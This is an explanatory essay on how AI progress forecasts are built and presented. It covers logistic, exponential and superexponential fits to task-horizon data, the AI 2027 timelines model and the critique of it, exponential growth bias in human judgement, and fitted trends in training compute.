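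They also proposed a model that multiplies two logistic curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning ability, which developers add by training an AI model to work through problems in steps. The fitted inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning was 6 June 2026. On this account, progress stayed fast after 2024 because reasoning improved rapidly while base ability flattened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides some independent support, since every model in it that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

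Suppose three components multiply together and each grows 50% a year. Their product grows about 3.4x a year at first, 2.25x once one component flattens, 1.5x once two have, and not at all once all three have. A product of S-curves can therefore look exponential for years, but it keeps its pace only if new components replace those that have flattened. Ge and colleagues accept that their projected plateau depends on there being no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave the likelihood of one to experts in the field. Epoch AI's index suggests a milder outcome than a plateau, since models without reasoning training have kept improving at a little under half the frontier's pace. If gains from reasoning ran out, progress might slow to roughly that rate.

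The June 2025 inflection also depends on how the fit measures error. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the task horizon, while Ge and colleagues' single logistic minimises squared errors in the task horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for an old model whose true value is 4, and 330 minutes for a new model whose true value is 300. On the raw scale, the squared errors are 16 and 900, so the 10% miss on the new model counts about 56 times as much as the twofold miss on the old one. On the log scale, the twofold miss counts about 53 times as much as the 10% miss. A fit on the raw scale depends almost entirely on the few most recent models. If measurement errors are roughly proportional to the task horizon, as seems likely for values that range from seconds to hours, the log scale is better.

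The paper acknowledges most of these limitations. It says that comparing fits with different error measures is unfair, that its models have more parameters than METR's, that it tested them only on the data used to fit them, and that the multiplication of components needs validation. It presents itself as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal".

The paper's single logistic curve was wrong within months. Alexander puts the paper first among his examples of premature sigmoids and reproduces a chart that compares the next model released with the fitted curve. By autumn 2026, the frontier had passed 16 hours, the point beyond which METR leaves models out of its trend fits. A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025 could reach 16 hours only if it had already been at least at 8 hours that June, far above anything METR had measured by then.

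The two-component model has not failed in the same way. Its projection and METR's exponential nearly coincide until about 3 July 2026, so strong results before then don't favour either. They separate after that, around the time METR's tasks become too short to measure the best models. In early 2026, a METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents would exceed 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year, and doubted that colleagues could build enough long tasks to check.

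### Doublings that take less and less time

The best-known forecast of a steepening curve comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a timelines model. The model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends the task-horizon trend until it reaches a level the forecasters judge sufficient for a superhuman coder.

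According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), the original version gave 45% weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It gave 10% to growth slower than exponential, which leaves 45% for the plain exponential. (Strictly, each doubling needs 10% less growth in effective compute. This comes to the same thing while effective compute grows at a steady rate.)

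The rule has a surprising consequence. If the first doubling takes time D, then all the doublings together take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

An infinite number of doublings would take only ten times as long as the first one. The original model's median for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the task horizon would become infinite after 45 months.

| Doublings completed | Multiple of the starting value | Months at a constant 4.5-month doubling time | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
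|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 32x | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1,024x | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million x | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | about 1 billion x | 135 | 43.1 |
| no limit | infinite | never | 45 |

A task horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches 256 hours, or about six working weeks, after ten doublings, and 131 working years after twenty. The two columns are only four months apart after five doublings, so the data could fit either view for a long time. The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took 5% less, the limit would be 20 times the length of the first doubling instead of 10.

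The AI Futures Project says an AI would have an infinite task horizon if it could do everything a human expert can, however long the task takes the human. The measure compares AI with people, so such an AI would still be finite in every other respect. METR's researchers made the same observation when they introduced the measure. If companies ever build such an AI, the curve must rise faster than an exponential at some point before then.

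This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the steepening begins. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Its case for an earlier start relies on a second argument, about skills. Doubling task length from one minute to two mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier.

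Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, tried to estimate the speedup by comparing the difficulty of going from one hour to four hours with that of going from one week to four weeks. His answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. A comparison between weeks and years implied 30% less. These intuitions, which he does not regard as strong evidence, suggest that the model's 10% reduction is too large for short tasks and too small for long ones.

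### The critique of AI 2027 and the revised dates

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection is that the formula for the limit, D/(1 − 0.9), does not contain the starting value. If AI could do only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the formula would still give an infinite task horizon after 45 months.

AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting value should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This fixes the problem, since the first of the about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes would then take about 16 years. The adjusted curve also implies things about the past that forecasters can check.

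GPT-3, a 2020 model with an estimated task horizon of about two seconds at an 80% success rate, provides a rough check. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, the 10% rule puts the two-second horizon about 5.7 years earlier, and a constant 4.5-month doubling time puts it about 3.3 years earlier. The true gap was a little under five years. A constant doubling time of 196 days gives 4.7 years, which fits better than either, but a slightly gentler superexponential would fit just as well. The AI Futures Project gives such early points little weight because they come from different and much simpler tasks. It also says that the apparent steepening in the data is weak evidence compared with its conceptual arguments, so the case for a superexponential curve rests mainly on those arguments.

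titotal also found an error in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up AI research. Its correction alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, notes that another of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had separately moved his own median to 2028 because of events since publication.

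A shift of 27 months is large for a forecast that originally looked 28 months ahead. The forecasters regard such corrections as normal in a young field, and argue that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. titotal argues that nobody should base life decisions on a model that has neither strong theory nor a record of success. The revised model still gives a substantial chance of very fast progress, so the corrections don't refute the scenario, but they show that its date depended on details few readers would have checked.

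The forecasters now think they should have given the superexponential curve a probability above 45%. Their overall timelines have still lengthened, partly because they raised their estimate of the current doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months.

### Feedback from AI research

A curve could also steepen because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The usual model of this feedback is

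rate of improvement = k × A^r

where A is the level of capability. Growth is exponential if r = 1, and A reaches infinity on a finite date if r is greater than 1. The 10% rule is the same equation with r at about 1.15, so a modest departure from 1 is enough.

Ord shows that the model predicts infinite growth at a finite date because it sets the rate of improvement to a power of A, and that growth can steepen without this assumption. If the rate is A × log A instead, growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. A forecaster who expects acceleration therefore need not predict an explosion or a date for one.

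Ord also discusses the *generation time*, the time from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. If each cycle takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of cycles fit before any date, and capability stays finite however much each cycle adds. Under the 10% rule, the twentieth doubling would take 18 days and the fortieth about two, so developers would have to keep shortening the cycle or get several doublings from each one. Ord expects that a superexponential period would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the cycle. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for their own model, in which any fixed delay before new systems join the research effort prevents an explosion.

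This counts against reading the curve as unlimited growth in ability. It doesn't rule out an infinite task horizon as the AI Futures Project defines it, because that requires only an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length.

A curve can also steepen first and flatten later. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained growth towards infinity a strong assumption, because natural systems usually meet frictions long before that point and follow an S-curve. They add that nobody knows where those frictions begin for automated AI research. Population growth is a cautionary example. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 three scientists fitted a curve to two millennia of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. Lindy's law would not have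 predicted the slowdown either, since it gives a 2,000-year-old trend a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years.

### Evidence that could separate the three

So far, goodness of fit has done little to show which curve growth follows. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, compared three curves. An exponential explained 87% of the variation, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date explained 82%, and a straight line explained 46%. This rules out the straight line, but the gap of five percentage points between the other two is a weak basis for choosing between them. When the researchers refitted the second curve to resampled data, the date at which it reached infinity was highly sensitive to noise.

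Li and colleagues calculate how much data an ideal observer would need to tell acceleration from steady growth. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial pace. The minimum number of improvements is approximately

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the pace rises with each improvement, and z depends on the accepted error rate (1.645 for 5%). If each improvement is a doubling that takes 10% less time than the last, ℓ is 0.105 and n is about 14. Under AI 2027's original numbers, 14 doublings take 35 of the 45 months before the task horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling consists of ten smaller improvements, the observer needs about 66 of them, which take 23 months. The formula assumes improvements arrive very irregularly, so the observer would get an answer sooner if progress were steadier. But real observers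 see far less than the ideal one, and may be unable to confirm an acceleration until most of it has happened.

The shape also depends on the measure, so a bend that appears on only one measure may be a property of that measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the success rates of METR's human testers instead of a fixed 50%, and finds stronger support for a superexponential curve on that measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's results with a model that better predicts task success overall, and gets new estimates of the task horizons.

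Predictions made in advance are more informative than curves fitted to existing data, as the June 2025 inflection shows. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, imitates such a test by fitting the trend only to earlier models and comparing it with later ones. It also follows METR's rule of omitting task horizons above 16 hours. This is sensible because those values are unreliable, but it removes the points where the three curves differ most. Testing models on longer tasks with reliable human completion times would therefore do more to show which curve is right than testing more models on the current tasks.

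Evidence about causes could distinguish between the views sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest comparing independent trend lines, such as compute growth and task horizons, to see whether they agree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in task horizons and compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and software progress continued at its old pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. The paper's range for the software share, 31% to 71%, gives a doubling time of between 185 and 423 days. A much longer doubling time would mean that software progress had depended on compute, or was running out. If the task horizon still doubled every 131 days, software progress must have sped up, as the feedback argument predicts.

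This test needs compute and capability data for the same systems over several years. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that few entries in the public record contain both, that some benchmarks changed scale between versions, and that many results come from a small number of sources.

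## Large multiples from small bases and how people judge them

Readers usually see an AI forecast as a single multiple, such as 300,000x, without the growth curve. The multiple combines the growth rate, the time elapsed and the forecaster's choice of base, so the same trend can look modest or astonishing depending on how someone presents it.

### Compounding and the choice of base

OpenAI estimated in *AI and compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000x since 2012. It would have grown only 7x at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

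The doubling times behind these figures are 3.4 months and 24 months, so training compute doubled about seven times as often. An increase of 300,000x takes about 18 doublings, or a little over five years at that pace. Over those years, the sevenfold difference in doubling rate compounds to a ratio of about 43,000 between the two multiples. The table shows how strongly this ratio depends on the length of the period.

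| Period | Doubling every 3.4 months | Doubling every 24 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.5x | 1.4x | 8 |
| 2 years | 133x | 2x | 67 |
| 5 years | about 205,000x | 5.7x | about 36,000 |
| 10 years | about 42 billion x | 32x | about 1.3 billion |

The comparison also depends on which version of Moore's law the forecaster uses. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier OpenAI wording that gave Moore's law an 18-month doubling time and a 12x increase. Lowering that increase to 7x raised the ratio of AI compute growth to Moore's law growth from 25,000 to 43,000 without any change in AI.

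OpenAI's chart starts from a tiny base: AlexNet, an image-recognition model trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by one method and 0.0054 by another (a petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 operations), and aimed for each estimate to be accurate within a factor of two or three. An error in the base distorts the cumulative multiple much more than the annual growth rate. If the true base were three times larger, the multiple would fall from 300,000x to 100,000x, but the annual growth factor would fall only from about 11.5 to 9.3.

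A larger multiple can go with slower average growth. OpenAI later added models going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. Counting from 1959 adds about 26 doublings and raises the cumulative multiple to roughly 28 trillion, but it lowers the average growth factor to 1.7x a year.

### The same forecast from different bases

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. Both numbers describe the same point on the same trend line, which doubles about every seven months. The forecast sounds more dramatic when measured from GPT-4 because that multiple is 25 times as large, but the difference is progress already made by the time of GPT-5.

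The unit is a bigger problem than the base. The projection uses METR's data and measures the difficulty of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, so "200 times more capable" means a task horizon 200 times as long. A model with a half-hour task horizon would go to 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Readers can picture that change, but they can't picture "200 times more capable" in the same way.

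Other measures give very different multiples for the same models. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a framework that scores AI across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. By that measure GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4, not 25 times, and no future model could be even twice as capable as GPT-5 because the scale stops at 100%. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but the unit would be misleading even if it did.

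Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the limits on scaling avoided some of these problems by comparing one multiple with another. It concluded that developers could probably train a model in 2030 that exceeds GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2. The estimates are about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 2 × 10^29 for the 2030 model, so each step is roughly 10,000x. People have used both GPT-2 and GPT-4 and know how much they differ, so the comparison helps readers judge how large the next step would be, though not whether it is feasible.

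Comparing the next 10,000x increase in compute with the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4 has two weaknesses. The first increase took about four years and the second would take about seven, so annual growth would fall from about 10x to 3.7x. Other improvements also contributed to the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that effective compute grew between 100,000x and 1,000,000x, or closer to 10,000,000x when improvements made after pretraining are included. To repeat the improvement that users saw, developers would have to repeat the gains in efficiency as well as compute.

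### When a past multiple can repeat

A 100-fold increase adds $99 million to a base of $1 million and $990 billion to a base of $10 billion. Both increases have the same height on a logarithmic chart, but many investors could pay for the first and hardly anyone could pay for the second.

In any series that keeps doubling, each doubling adds about as much as all the previous growth combined, so a sceptic could have objected at any point that the next step was bigger than anything before it. A rising base is therefore not enough reason to expect growth to slow, unless the sceptic can also identify a specific limit.

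A past multiple is good evidence for an equal future one if the process behind it works the same way at the larger scale and still has room to operate. Reinvested revenue might meet this condition for a long time. Taking a larger share of a fixed supply cannot. A company's AI compute equals the world's AI compute multiplied by the company's share, so

growth of the company's compute = growth of world compute × growth of the company's share

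A company with 0.1% of the world's AI compute could increase its compute 100-fold, to 10% of the total, without anyone making another chip. To do so again, it would need the world's supply to grow at least tenfold, even if it had every chip.

This limit already matters for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. That share can rise at most seven- to tenfold. According to the article, the leading companies may capture a much larger share of the supply within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total production. If total supply grew 2.5x a year, the recent rate Epoch AI reports for new capacity, a company with a constant share would need about five years to increase its compute 100-fold.

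In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and it put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. Starting from $5 million, another 300,000x increase in compute at constant prices would have required $1.5 trillion of hardware, one and a half times that annual budget. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years" but warned that past trends alone could not predict how long, and it did not forecast another 300,000x increase.

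By 2024 the base was much larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* puts OpenAI's spending on compute that year at about $6 billion, so 100 times as much compute would cost about $600 billion a year at constant prices. If chip performance per dollar kept improving 1.49x a year, reaching that level in five years would require spending about $82 billion a year by the end. Whether that is plausible depends on revenue and chip production, and the earlier multiple gives little information about either.

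### AI research effort and human research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, partly because total AI cognitive labour is growing "more than 500x faster" than total human cognitive labour. This is one of the most widely repeated comparisons of growth rates.

Their estimate for AI multiplies two trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls about 10x a year, and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5x a year. Together these allow 25 times as many copies each year at the same capability. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year. A 25x increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate, the figure they give in their detailed calculation.

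The 600 is therefore a ratio of annual percentages, and other ways to compare the same two trends give much smaller numbers.

| Comparison | AI | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth in a year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 |
| Percentage growth in a month | 31% | 0.33% | 94 |
| Doubling time | 2.6 months | 17.7 years | 82 |
| Annual growth factor | 25x | 1.04x | 24 |

The ratio of doubling times is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the period chosen for measuring growth. The ratio of 600 compares percentage growth over a year, which is an arbitrary choice, and a longer period would give a larger ratio.

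MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that total research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Whether this is true depends on how the slowdown is defined. If it divides the annual percentage by 100, AI research effort grows 24% a year, six times as fast as human research effort, and the claim holds once AI supplies a large part of the total. The claim is wrong if each doubling instead takes 100 times as long, because AI research effort then grows only 3.3% a year, slower than human research effort.

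Each of these ratios compares growth rates and leaves out levels. Suppose AI research effort is currently one thousandth of the human total. If it grows 25x in a year, it adds 2.4% of the human total, while human researchers add 4%. Even growing "600 times faster", AI adds more research effort than humans do only once it exceeds one six-hundredth of the human total.

But if the growth rate holds, a low starting level delays AI only briefly. AI would catch up in about two years from one six-hundredth of the human total, and in a little over four from one millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of perhaps 100,000 expert-level AI researchers alongside roughly ten million human researchers. On trend, AI would then catch up in about 17 months. Someone who accepts both the trend and the premise that copies of AI models can do research has good reason not to worry about the starting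 level.

The argument depends heavily on that premise, because extra copies of a model that cannot do research add no research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse state clearly that they expect the overall growth rate to jump only once AI labour starts to rival human labour. They argue separately that it will, citing test results in science and coding, which they accept are not the same as real research. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay that retells the argument for a wider audience, makes the condition easier to miss. It describes the 25x as growth in "the number of AI researchers we can create", as if the copies were already researchers.

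Another objection is that the comparison adjusts AI labour for better hardware and software but makes no comparable adjustment for people, who also get better computers and tools every year. But the adjustment would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If human research effort grew 20% a year instead of 4%, its doubling time would still be about 18 times that of AI labour.

The two AI trends may also slow at the same time. If models stopped becoming cheaper to run, investors would have less reason to pay for more compute, so multiplying the two growth factors understates the risk of a slowdown. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider slower growth in a conservative scenario, where AI research effort grows 5x a year after reaching parity with humans, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase.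 Their conclusion can therefore hold even if growth is much slower, but it depends on AI research effort reaching parity with humans.

### Experiments on exponential growth

O'Neill and colleagues quote the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest shortcoming is its inability to understand the exponential function. They warn that society may underestimate AI for this reason. Psychologists have studied this error, called *exponential growth bias*, since the 1970s.

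In the best-known experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked participants to continue a series that multiplied by about 2.7 each year. The correct value for the tenth year is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half that value, and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe a simple model that fitted the earlier answers. Participants seemed to apply a constant growth factor that was much too small, typically equivalent to less than a fifth of the true growth on a logarithmic scale. If someone perceived training compute in this way, they would expect five years of growth at 4.5x a year to total about 4.5x at most, while the forecast would be 1,850x. Giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations, so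 a chart showing many AI models may not help either.

An answer below the exponential one can still be reasonable. When an experiment presents only past values, participants have to decide whether the growth will continue. Many real growth trends level off, and participants who know this may sensibly predict slower growth. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) goes further and presents the 1975 experiment as an example of flawed research, so the case for exponential growth bias should also rest on other experiments.

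Several later studies found the same error in practical settings. In McKenzie and Liersch's *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated the final balance. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too many cases for the first three days and too few for the last two, as they would if they had assumed nearly linear growth.

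Participants in that study were estimating past values, so expectations of a future slowdown cannot explain their error. The direction of the bias therefore looks fairly robust, but its size varies widely with the growth rate, the period and how the question is asked.

### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested how much the form of the question matters. They recruited 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities and asked them not to use calculators. Each student read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and saw one of four descriptions of the same growth, assigned at random.

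| Description of growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

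Participants were given the growth rate, so those who answered too low had misjudged what it implied. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600 cases after 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 was much closer to that linear result than to the roughly one million cases that compounding gives.

Using doubling times raised the median answer 17-fold, but only to about a quarter of the correct value. Part of the improvement may come from easy arithmetic, since 30 days is exactly ten three-day doublings. Asking how long the country had until it reached a million cases helped more, and the median student answered correctly. Even unbiased guesses would underestimate growth about half the time, so the 42% in the third row is not a sign of systematic underestimation.

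Slower growth produced smaller errors. For a disease that doubled every eight days, the median estimate after 30 days was 15,000 cases, slightly above the correct 13,000. The results are therefore more relevant to training compute, which grows by large factors, than to slower-growing measures such as chip performance per dollar.

Schonger and Sele's later paper, *Intuition and exponential growth*, reports the same medians and group sizes for the questions about cases, so it appears to analyse the same students and should not count as a replication. Schonger and Sele also found that students who knew about exponential growth bias still made the error, and they describe mixed results from attempts to teach people to avoid it. Forecasters may therefore reduce the error more by changing how they present a number than by warning readers about the bias.

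Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a falling quantity instead of a rising one, both in numbers and in graphs. A forecaster can describe the same algorithmic progress as efficiency tripling each year or as the compute needed for a given result falling by two thirds each year, and readers may judge the trend more accurately in the second form.

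### Linear and logarithmic graphs

An exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which should make it easier to extend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extrapolate linear and exponential trends from scatterplots. They varied the axis scale, the noise in the data, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, so their difficulty with exponential trends comes from the shape of the curve rather than from extrapolation itself.

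*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested how a graph's scale affects predictions. The 122 participants each made predictions from 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated growth most when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced. Their predictions from logarithmic scales were close to the correct values.

A logarithmic scale creates other errors, though. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people using a linear scale answered about 90% of simple questions about the graph correctly, but around 40% chose the wrong answer when they had to compare curves and predict future growth. The logarithmic scale helped with that prediction, but people read its small tick marks as if they were evenly spaced. They also overestimated growth when asked to estimate it, while people using the linear scale underestimated it.

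Readers can easily mistake a logarithmic axis for a linear one on a chart of training compute. The point halfway between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP on a logarithmic axis is about 3.2 × 10^25, but a linear reading gives 5.5 × 10^25. That error of about 70% is large for a reader who wants the training compute of a particular model, but it equals only four or five months of growth at 4.5x a year.

The choice of graph can also change opinions. Social Science Space's *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19* (2020) describes research in which people understood logarithmic graphs of deaths poorly, and the graphs affected their attitudes and policy preferences. In the coronavirus study by Lammers and colleagues, participants who were helped through the arithmetic step by step became more supportive of social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona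 Measures* describes this help as a fairly simple educational measure. A forecaster's choice of format can therefore influence what readers think should happen.

### Why the effects pull both ways

Exponential growth bias makes correct projections look absurd. Someone who hears that compute grows 350% a year and expects a modest increase after five years will find the correct multiple, about 1,850x, hard to believe. That disbelief comes from misjudging how growth compounds and is not evidence that growth will slow. On this view, forecasters who trust the trend are right that many people dismiss it too quickly.

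But the same difficulty also leads people to underestimate how much a slowdown matters, which can make a trend look unstoppable. Schonger and Sele asked how many infections a country would avoid if it cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600, and 94% of the students given growth rates answered too low. Someone making a similar mistake about AI would think that slightly slower growth barely changes a forecast. But if training compute grew 3x a year instead of 4.5x, the five-year multiple would be 243x instead of about 1,850x, a reduction of 87%.

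A cumulative multiple also already includes the compounding, so exponential growth bias no longer protects readers from overconfidence. A person who sees "300,000x since 2012" may assume that growth of that size will happen again. Without the base, the reader cannot tell that the growth began with two graphics cards, or that another 300,000x at constant prices would cost more than the world spends on hardware in a year.

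People may also struggle to grasp the size of very large numbers. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which people had this trouble with government spending. If the same is true of AI forecasts, forecasts of 5,000x and 50,000x will leave readers with much the same impression, and a tenfold error will barely affect how credible they find a forecast.

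These results come from experiments on epidemics, savings, public spending and artificial series, so applying them to AI is an inference. Participants mostly answered by intuition, whereas professional forecasters calculate their multiples, so exponential growth bias is more likely to affect the forecasters' readers than their models. The bias concerns what follows from a given growth rate, so someone who understands compounding perfectly can still doubt that the rate will last.

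### Figures to give together

A fair presentation gives the multiple along with the figures a reader needs to interpret it. The figures for OpenAI's 2018 estimate are below. The final value and annual growth factor are calculated from the published numbers.

| Figure | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2017 |
| Base | about 0.006 petaflop/s-days (two graphics cards for five to six days) |
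| Final value | about 1,700 petaflop/s-days |
| Cumulative multiple | 300,000x |
| Growth factor and doubling time | about 11.5x a year, or 3.4 months |
| Accuracy of each compute estimate | within a factor of two or three |
| Room for further growth | hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware |

People judge dates better than amounts, so a projection should also give the date when the quantity will reach its target and show how that date changes if growth slows. For example, a 1,000-fold increase in training compute takes 4.6 years at 4.5x a year and 6.3 years at 3x a year.

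## Training compute: the record and the growth rates fitted to it

Analysts have fitted very different growth rates to training compute. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, the source of the 300,000x figure, found a doubling time of 3.4 months. A 2022 analysis of a larger dataset found 5.7 months, and in 2024 Epoch AI recommended a growth factor of 4x to 5x a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 205,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 1,500-fold at the 2022 rate. The estimates differ mostly because analysts include different years and count different models.

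### Three datasets

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI fitted their line to 15 systems. They chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Where possible, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which they usually assumed was a third of the maximum. In most cases they checked the figures with the researchers who built the system.

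This rule selects projects that used a lot of compute, which are not always the influential ones. The original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the top of OpenAI's chart, used nearly 20,000 times as much in the same year. OpenAI left the transformer out of the trend and listed it separately, among important results that needed little compute.

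OpenAI had several reasons to think that the growth could continue. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers might be able to combine several known methods of spreading training over more chips. Companies also used most of their AI compute for inference (running finished models), so they already had, or could afford, many more chips than any training run used.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. To be included, a system had to learn from data, have published experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Because citations take time to build up, the researchers used their own judgement for models from 2020 onward. They dropped a few models that used unusually little compute for their time but kept those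 that used unusually large amounts.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. In a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, it doubled only every 9.9 months. Sevilla et al. first picked this group by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The paper makes no forecast. It suggests that the slower growth among large models could be noise, or could result from the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, or large models that companies never disclosed.

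Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333 compute estimates for models released between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. Compute for these frontier models grew 5.3x a year over the whole period, but a line that bends in 2018 fitted much better, with growth of 4.2x a year after the bend. Epoch AI expected growth of 4x to 5x a year to continue if no new bottleneck or large breakthrough intervened, mainly because it found similar rates across all notable models, recent frontier models and the largest models of individual companies.

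| Analysis | Models counted | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months | about 205,000x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 91 milestone models | 2012–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months | about 1,500x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months | about 67x |
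| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months | about 1,200x |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months | about 4,200x |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months | about 1,300x |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, with the AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 3.3x | 7.0 months | about 390x |
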